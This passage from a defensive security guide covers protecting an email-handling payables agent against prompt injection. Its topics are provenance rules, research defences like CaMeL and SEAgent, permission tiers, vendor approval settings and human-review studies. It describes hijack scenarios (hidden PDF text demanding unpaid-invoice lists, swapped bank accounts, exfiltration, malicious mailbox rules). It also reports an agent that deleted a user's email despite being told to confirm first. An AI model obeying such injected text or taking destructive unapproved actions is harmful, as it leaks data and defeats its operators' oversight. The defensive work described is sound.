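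However, an outsider controls most of the fields that the rule relies on. An attacker who can get a message into the mailbox could put a second address in Cc or Reply-To, and the agent could then write to it. The rule can also block legitimate replies. When Ana forwards a new supplier's message, the supplier's address may appear only in the copied text, so the agent couldn't reply to the supplier even if she asked it to.

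Besides the suppliers' addresses in the accounting system, the payables framework could accept an address that Ana types in a request. It would accept that address only for that task, and only if it can separate her words from the text she forwarded. It should send an address from any other source to a clerk. Under this rule, the agent would refuse the forwarding in the October campaign because the destination came from the body of an email, even though the address belonged to the target company.

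### A payment request under a data-flow rule

Suppose Ana forwards an invoice for $12,000 to the payables agent and asks it to prepare the payment and tell the supplier that the invoice has arrived. The invoice PDF gives a new bank account and contains a request in hidden text for a list of all unpaid invoices.

The framework first has to separate Ana's request from the material she forwarded. This is hard because a plain-text email has no reliable marker for where her words end, and the subject line probably came from the original author. It would be safer for Ana to choose "prepare for payment" on an internal form and attach the email, so that the framework could treat everything in the attached email as outside text.

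Next, a model without any tools extracts the invoice number, amount and bank account from the PDF, and the framework labels all three as data from outside. The rule then applies to each action:

| Proposed action | Origin of the data | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Put the invoice number and amount in a draft payment | PDF | Allow, then compare with the purchase order |
| Replace the supplier's bank account | PDF | Refuse and alert a clerk |
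| Confirm receipt to billing@example.net | Address from the accounting system, invoice details from the PDF | Allow |
| Send the list of unpaid invoices to an address in the hidden text | Address from the PDF, list from the accounting system | Refuse |
| Send the same list to billing@example.net | Address and list both from the accounting system | Refuse, because only finance staff may read the list |

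A fixed outbound list would have stopped the fourth action but not the fifth, because billing@example.net is a permitted recipient. An attacker who controlled the supplier's mailbox could have used the fifth action to find out what example.com owed its other suppliers.

The rule can't verify that the amount is correct. It has to allow the amount to come from the invoice, so a PDF that lists $21,000 instead of $12,000 also satisfies it. The framework can catch that error only by comparing the invoice with the purchase order, and if there is no purchase order, a person has to check the amount.

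### Four systems that enforce rules outside the model

Researchers have built several systems that apply rules of this kind. They differ mainly in how much a rule can take into account.

Progent checks each tool call against a policy. For the invoice above, the policy could limit the send tool to billing@example.net and block the tool that deletes mail. Progent was the most effective existing defence in Wu and colleagues' tests, but more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded against it. They explain that an action can satisfy the policy and appear relevant to the task even when it is based on a false claim about the mailbox.

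CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. One model receives the user's request but not the outside text, and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads the outside text and extracts values from it but can't use any tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. An injected instruction can therefore change a value, such as an invoice amount, but can't add a new step to the plan.

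FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and ordinary code checks those labels against the policy before a tool call. FIDES can also store outside text in a variable instead of showing it to the planning model, so that reading one untrusted email doesn't make all the agent's later decisions untrustworthy.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) describes SEAgent, a framework based on mandatory access control. Under mandatory access control, the system enforces central rules that individual users and programs can't override. SEAgent attaches security attributes to every agent, tool and document database, and uses a graph to record how information moves between them. A policy can then block a path, allow it or require the user's approval. A company could, for instance, block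 any path from confidential mail to a tool that contacts outsiders.

Ji and colleagues treat an attack as an action that goes beyond what the user's request requires. If T_q is the smallest set of actions that would fulfil request *q*, then an action τ exceeds the agent's proper authority when

τ ∉ T_q

The definition is hard to apply because nobody knows T_q in advance for most requests. SEAgent's attributes and policies are a practical substitute, but how well they work depends on how well the people who wrote them anticipated the dangerous paths.

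No attack from InjecAgent or AgentDojo, two standard collections of attacks, succeeded against SEAgent. Agents completed about as many tasks with SEAgent as without any protection, while agents using IsolateGPT, an earlier system that gives each tool its own isolated model, completed up to 34% fewer. In tests with several cooperating agents, SEAgent raised the rate at which they achieved their goals by up to 10.7% and cut the text the models processed by more than 38%.

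These figures don't establish that SEAgent is safer than Progent. Wu and colleagues tested Progent against an attack designed for email, but they didn't test SEAgent, CaMeL or FIDES. In their trials, the simple injections often used in other benchmarks succeeded less than 9% of the time even without a defence, so a perfect score against older attacks may be weak evidence of protection against newer ones. SEAgent also assumes that the tools are trustworthy.

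Ji and colleagues criticise many earlier defences, including CaMeL, for relying on models that an attacker can deceive. That criticism seems only partly fair to CaMeL. A model writes CaMeL's plan, but that model doesn't read the outside text, and ordinary code enforces the policy.

### Who writes the policies, and what they cost

All four systems need somebody to decide what the agent may do with each kind of data:

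| System | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|
| Progent | Rules for tools and their arguments, suited to each task |
| CaMeL | A policy for each sensitive tool, and information about who may read each source |
| FIDES | Labels for the data that each tool returns, and a policy for which labels each tool accepts |
| SEAgent | Security attributes for agents, tools and databases, and rules for the paths between them |

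A software vendor can supply general rules, such as one that prevents outside text from choosing a recipient, but it can't know that example.com keeps its suppliers' verified bank accounts in the accounting system, or that only finance staff may see the list of unpaid invoices. The finance manager has to decide those points, and an administrator has to turn them into rules. A language model could draft the rules, but a person should check them.

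The work is manageable for a payables agent, which does a few things repeatedly. The five decisions in the payment example would cover much of its job. A general assistant for 2,000 employees is much harder, because its users ask for things that nobody anticipated. If Ana tells such an assistant to follow the instructions in an email, a system like CaMeL can't make a complete plan before reading the email. The system has to refuse, ask Ana to be more specific, or let the email influence the plan.

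Extra checks can also slow the agent down. CaMeL uses a second model to read outside text, and EmailStateGuard queries the mail service before certain actions. For an agent that processes invoices overnight, a delay of a few seconds would hardly matter.

Wrong refusals are likely to be a bigger burden on a payables team. In Ji and colleagues' tests, IsolateGPT wrongly flagged up to 20% of cases when a task needed several tools, while SEAgent's rate was very low in most scenarios. If example.com receives 500 invoices a month, wrongly stopping 20% of them would give the clerks 100 extra cases, compared with 10 at a rate of 2%. The company can estimate its own rate before the agent goes live by running the rules on a month of old invoices and having a clerk review every refusal.

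## Which tiers of access limit the damage, and what do they cost?

If an attack gets past every rule on senders and data, the harm depends on what the agent may do without a person's approval. An access tier is a level of permitted action, from only reading email to sending it without approval. Each higher tier saves the payables team some work but lets someone who hijacks the agent do more.

### Six tiers

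Microsoft and Google offer permissions that roughly match these tiers. The worst results assume that the agent can reach only payables@example.com.

| Tier | Microsoft permission | Gmail scope | Worst result of a hijack | Work saved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Metadata only | Mail.ReadBasic | gmail.metadata | Reveals who writes to the team, and about what | Sorts and counts mail, but can't process an invoice |
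| 2. Reading | Mail.Read | gmail.readonly | Leaks the mailbox through a link or image, or misleads a clerk | Saves searching; clerks write every reply |
| 3. Drafting | Mail.ReadWrite | gmail.readonly and gmail.compose | As above, plus a harmful draft that a clerk sends | Saves typing; clerks check and send every draft |
| 4. Sending with approval | Mail.Read and Mail.Send | gmail.readonly and gmail.send | As for reading, plus a harmful message that a clerk approves | One decision per message |
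| 5. Sending alone to listed recipients | Same as tier 4 | Same as tier 4 | Sends false or confidential messages to suppliers and colleagues | Clerks handle exceptions and maintain the list |
| 6. Sending alone to anyone | Same as tier 4 | Same as tier 4 | Emails the mailbox's contents to the attacker | No routine checks, but more to investigate afterwards |

Even metadata can be sensitive. A subject line may contain a sign-in code or the name of a confidential deal, and an attacker can also put an instruction there. But Mail.ReadBasic excludes message bodies and attachments, which contain most of a payables mailbox's secrets.

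Suppose the payables agent confirms receipt of 500 invoices a month and a clerk takes a minute to check each message. Tiers 3 and 4 both take about eight hours of the clerk's time a month. Tier 5 saves nearly all of it. Tier 6 saves almost no more time, because the company already knows its suppliers, but it lets a hijacked agent write to anyone. Tier 6 therefore seems a poor choice for this agent.

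### Permissions broader than the tier

The three sending tiers use the same permissions. Neither Mail.Send nor gmail.send restricts recipients or requires approval, so the company has to enforce those limits in the framework or the mail service. A stolen credential therefore gives tier 6 access unless the mail service has its own recipient list.

Microsoft's permission for drafting, Mail.ReadWrite, is also too broad, because it lets an application delete mail as well as create drafts. An agent with Mail.Read and Mail.Send can send messages but can't delete them, so moving it down from sending to drafting gives it a new way to do harm. The framework should withhold the delete tool from a drafting agent.

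Gmail's compose scope has the opposite problem, since it also permits sending, while Microsoft keeps drafting and sending separate.

Administrators can lose this separation by choosing a bundled role. Microsoft's "Application Mail Full Access" role combines Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send. Its "Application Exchange Full Access" role adds mailbox settings, calendars and contacts, none of which the payables agent needs.

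### Deleting, forwarding and changing rules

Moving a message to the bin belongs at tier 4 or 5, because a clerk can usually recover it. Most agents should not have permission to delete messages permanently at any tier, because it saves little work and an attacker can use it to destroy evidence. For Gmail, that means granting the modify scope instead of full access.

Forwarding should be restricted one tier more tightly than an ordinary reply, because it can disclose a whole earlier conversation. At tier 5, the payables agent could confirm receipt without approval but would still need approval to forward anything.

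Changing mailbox rules is riskier than sending email to any address, because a malicious rule, such as one that hides a supplier's warnings, keeps working after the company revokes the hijacked agent's credential. Microsoft's permission for these changes is MailboxSettings.ReadWrite, and Gmail's permission for changing filters is gmail.settings.basic. No routine payables task needs either permission.

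### Claude's Gmail connector

Anthropic's page *Gmail* describes Claude's Gmail connector as read-only, unable to create, send or modify messages. On 19 August, Android Authority (2026) reported that Claude could now send email. The read-only description was still online in October, so an administrator who relied on it would have underestimated what the connector could do.

Some users disliked the change. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* quotes one who worried that Claude might expose costs or another client's intellectual property. An approval step addresses that concern only if the user reads the message before approving it.

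In October, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* described Claude as needing approval by default to send, reply to or forward an email. By late November, Anthropic had added the condition "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, an automated check reviews Claude's actions in place of the user, so Claude can send an email without asking unless the check flags it as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions.

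Anthropic announced in a 22 October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them. If example.com has a Team plan, Ana's new chats may no longer require approval by default.

The company can restore the approval step. According to Anthropic, owners of Team and Enterprise organisations control the setting for each tool, and members can't override it. Example.com's owner should explicitly choose "Needs approval" for sending, replying and forwarding. On Enterprise plans, a custom role can impose a stricter setting, but it doesn't apply to owners, so the owner should ask an ordinary member to test the result in Auto mode.

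Requiring approval for every action would add needless prompts. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, Claude can by default use reading tools freely but needs approval for all writing tools, including those that create labels. Labels rarely do much harm, so the owner could let Claude apply them without approval and let the clerks concentrate on outgoing mail.

In October the connector could read only an attachment's metadata, but by late November Claude could open attachments of up to about 12 MB. This makes the connector more useful for invoices, but also lets hidden text in a PDF reach the model.

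The connector's settings may not cover other routes to the mailbox, such as Claude in Chrome, which a user could ask to operate Gmail's web page. Anthropic advises users to supervise Claude in Chrome closely when it handles money or sends messages in their name. Claude's Microsoft 365 connector has its own tools, which since 7 July have included tools for sending mail and updating mailbox settings, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Example.com should block the settings tool even if it allows sending.

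### Google's server for agents

Google runs a Gmail server that connects to Claude and other AI applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools. Google (2026) opened it to developers in a public preview in May. In August, *Configure the Gmail MCP server* listed tools for reading, drafting and labelling, but none for sending. Google still told developers to request the gmail.compose scope, which permits sending.

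By December, Google had added tools to send, reply, forward, move mail to the bin and create filters. A company that had approved gmail.compose for drafting had therefore granted permission to send before the send tool existed. If it wants an agent that only reads mail, it should grant only gmail.readonly, because Google limits each tool call to the scopes in the token.

Google's approval step is stronger than one that exists only in the AI application. Google's server requests confirmation before sensitive actions such as sending, and a user's approval can't override an administrator's block. Applications that can't show the confirmation request can use a second server address, which offers only the tools and results that need no approval prompt under the default policy.

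Google confirms that the approval requests also apply to service accounts that impersonate users across the company. An unattended agent with such an account can run only the actions that need no interactive approval. For payables, it could prepare drafts overnight and leave them for a clerk. The server still depends on the connected application to show the requests to a person, so the company should check that its own software can't answer the requests automatically.

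Google offers a narrower approval rule in Workspace Studio, its tool for building automated workflows. Google's *Require approval for flows* says that administrators can require approval for steps that share data outside the organisation. Internal messages don't add to the approval queue. The rule suits a company mainly worried about leaks, but it wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from misleading a colleague.

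Google lets administrators choose which data each of its own work agents may request. By default, an agent may request all Google data, so an administrator has to set any limits.

### OpenAI's controls

OpenAI separates what ChatGPT can do from when it must ask. Administrators can enable reading and writing actions separately in apps that support this, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. They can also choose whether to enable all new actions an app gains, enable only those that read, or disable them. Disabling new actions would protect a company from changes like those Google and Anthropic made in 2026, when tools for reading or drafting email gained the ability to send it.

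OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four approval settings:

- "Always ask" requires approval for reading and writing.
- "Allow read actions" requires approval only for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets ChatGPT approve actions it considers low-risk.
- "Allow all actions" removes the extra prompts.

The standard workspace-wide menu doesn't offer "Allow all actions", although administrators may find it for an individual app. OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need more review. Members of managed workspaces don't get a lasting "Always allow" button on approval prompts, so Ana can't permanently waive approval when she's in a hurry.

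Those settings cover ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT's Workspace Agents have separate controls, which each agent's builder sets within the workspace's policies. If example.com used one of these agents for payables, the administrator would need to inspect that agent's settings too.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can also send from a shared Outlook mailbox if the user's Microsoft permissions and the workspace settings allow it. A hijacked assistant in Ana's account could then send email from payables@example.com as well as from Ana's own address.

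Of the three companies, Google most clearly separates the approval request from the application running the model. OpenAI has the most useful control over newly added actions. Anthropic's owner settings can be just as strict for sending email, but an organisation that keeps the defaults gets less human review than it did in October.

### Matching the tier to the sender

A single tier for the whole agent gives everyone who messages it the same access, but a stranger shouldn't get the same access as a finance manager. Varonis proposes limiting the agent's data by the source of the task, and distinguishes email from a verified colleague, email from an outsider and an internal chat message from the agent's user.

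Anthropic applies a similar rule when several people use Claude in a shared channel. Claude uses each person's connectors only for that person's requests, so a colleague can't search Ana's mail through her connectors.

For payables, the rules could look like this:

| Sender | What the agent may look up | What it may do alone | What waits for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named approver in finance | Invoices, purchase orders and supplier records | Prepare a payment and send reports to listed finance colleagues | Releasing the payment or changing bank details |
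| Other colleague | The status of one invoice | Send that status to the colleague's verified address | Any other request |
| Listed supplier | That supplier's own invoices and purchase orders | Confirm receipt to the billing address on record | Any other reply |
| Stranger | Nothing | Nothing | Deciding whether to add the sender to the list |

The second row needs an exception to the outbound list, because any of 2,000 colleagues may ask for an invoice's status. The framework should write that reply from a fixed template and send it only to the colleague who asked.

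In the first row, a payment still needs approval in the accounting system, because an attacker may control the named approver's mailbox. Someone other than the requester should approve it.

When a task involves text from several people, David C's rule gives the agent only the access of the least trusted one. If *t(s)* is the highest tier the company allows for sender *s*, and *W* is the set of people who may have written the material in the model's prompt, the safe limit is

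T = min t(s), for all s in W

When Ana forwards a stranger's message, the agent drops to the stranger's tier, which has no access. To get the invoice processed, she can submit it through an internal form, which keeps her request separate from the stranger's text.

Varonis suggests having a person approve the first message to a new address. If example.com adds one supplier a month, this would take the clerks about a minute a month. For a sales agent, almost every message is a first contact, so a person would have to approve almost every message.

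The approval should cover one message, and adding the address to the outbound list should be a separate decision, to guard against two-step phishing. Varonis would also require a person's approval before an agent forwards credentials, routes information outside the company or acts on a financial request. It describes these architectural measures as the fixes that worked in its testing, but publishes no results for them. The case for them rests on how they work and on the agent's failure to verify senders despite written instructions to do so.

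### How well people check

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 97% of permission prompts. This could be a sign of approval fatigue, the tendency to click through prompts without reading them, or it could mean that most requests were safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they seem to pay more attention to a whole plan than to a stream of small actions.

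Anthropic then ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Detection fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

People caught only six dangerous commands that the check missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053. This is strong evidence against asking a clerk to approve hundreds of near-identical messages.

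The study is weaker evidence against having people approve a few important emails. The testers reviewed programming commands on an artificial project and had nothing to lose, while a payables clerk knows the suppliers and may have to explain a missing payment. Anthropic, which ran the study before making Auto mode the default, also has an interest in showing that fewer interruptions are safe.

Auto mode also did well against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models in Auto mode, and none succeeded. However, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without the extra safeguards, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The researchers had developed the attacks against an older model. In a separate test with synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation,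 the check missed 7% of the attacks after Anthropic improved it. Neither result shows how often the check would catch a plausible email to the wrong supplier.

Automated checks seem best for routine actions, and human review for rare actions with serious consequences. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### What an approver needs to see

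A clerk learns almost nothing from an approval prompt that only names the tool. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reviewer had to click "Details" to read the exact email before allowing it, a step a busy clerk might skip.

The approval page should show all of the following without an extra click:

- every recipient's full address, including Cc and Bcc, with new addresses marked
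- the complete message and its attachments
- the email that prompted the action and its verified sender
- for a change to a record, the old and new values

The framework should build the approval page from the actual tool call. If the model summarises the message instead, a hijacked agent can describe an email to a stranger as a routine reply to a supplier. The approval should apply only to the version shown on the page, so any later change to the text or recipients cancels it.

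### Keeping the approval step outside the model

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, reported on X that an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Messages from her phone didn't stop it, and she had to run to the computer where it was working. By her account, the agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software compressed the conversation to save space and lost her instruction.

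Nobody had attacked the agent. Yue's account is the only source, and a single incident can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates why an instruction in the prompt is a poor approval step. A framework that blocked every deletion without a recorded approval would have stopped the agent even after it forgot the instruction.

Claude Code's "deny" rules block an action in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Withholding a permission is a stronger control, because an agent without Mail.Send can't send email through Microsoft's service, whatever the model outputs or the framework allows.

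The agent also needs a stop button that works even if the agent ignores instructions. At example.com, a clerk should be able to disable the agent's tools from a phone. The administrator can then revoke the agent's credential.

### Official guidance

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, uses an email assistant as an example in its 2025 *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. The assistant only needs to summarise mail, but its tool can also send mail, so a malicious message can make the assistant forward private information. OWASP calls this "excessive agency" and attributes it to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. It recommends using a tool that can only read mail, granting read-only permission and having a person press send.

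OWASP's 2026 list for agentic applications adds the principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task requires. The list also warns that people may trust a persuasive agent too readily. The 2025 advice to have a person press send therefore seems less sufficient now.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar position in a 2025 post by David C, which advised limiting what a confused model can do. In 2026, it joined CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and other countries' agencies in publishing *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which recommends starting with low-risk tasks and avoiding broad access to sensitive data.

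In 2025, researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, found that repeating hijacking attempts 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, so one successful defence is little evidence that an agent can withstand a persistent attacker. In a 2026 paper on agent identity and authorisation, NIST asked how organisations can define least privilege for an agent whose actions they can't fully predict. Nobody has settled how to apply that principle to a general assistant. It is easier to apply to a payables agent because its few tasks are known in advance.

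### Moving an agent up or down

A company should let an agent act without approval on one type of action at a time. For example, the payables agent might be allowed to confirm receipt on its own once it has proved reliable, while a clerk still approves every other reply.

Whether approval is worth its cost depends on four quantities. Let *e* be the share of messages with a harmful error, *q* the chance that a reviewer catches one, *L* the loss from an error that gets through and *c* the cost of reviewing a message. Approval pays for itself when

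q × e × L > c

Suppose 0.5% of messages contain an error, reviewers catch half of these errors, and each review costs $0.50. If a typical error costs $50 to fix, each review prevents only about $0.13 of loss on average, which is less than it costs. If an error costs $2,000, each review prevents $5 of loss. But if fatigue cuts the detection rate from 50% to 5%, the benefit falls to $0.50 and the review only breaks even. Sending fewer messages for review can therefore make each review more valuable by reducing fatigue.

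The company can measure *q* by occasionally placing a deliberately wrong message in the approval queue, with sending blocked for that message. It can estimate *e* from the clerks' corrections. If a clerk carefully checks 600 messages and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 0.5%. Checking that many takes about five weeks at 25 messages per working day.

These figures describe ordinary mistakes, and an attacker may deliberately cause a much larger loss. Before promoting an action, the company should also check that it could bear the worst result in the table of tiers, and that ordinary code limits the recipients and the data. A change of bank details fails this check however well the agent has performed.

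Several events should move an action down a tier until somebody has investigated:

- The agent writes to a wrong recipient or reveals confidential information.
- The company changes the model, or a vendor adds tools or changes an approval default.
- The agent gains access to another mailbox or database.
- An alert suggests that an attacker controls a permitted account.
- Reviewers start missing the deliberately wrong messages.

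The demotion should take effect in the framework first, because Microsoft can take up to two hours to apply a narrower permission. In the last case, requiring approval for more messages would make the problem worse, so the company should shorten the queue instead, for example by blocking an action it rarely needs or replacing free-form replies with templates.
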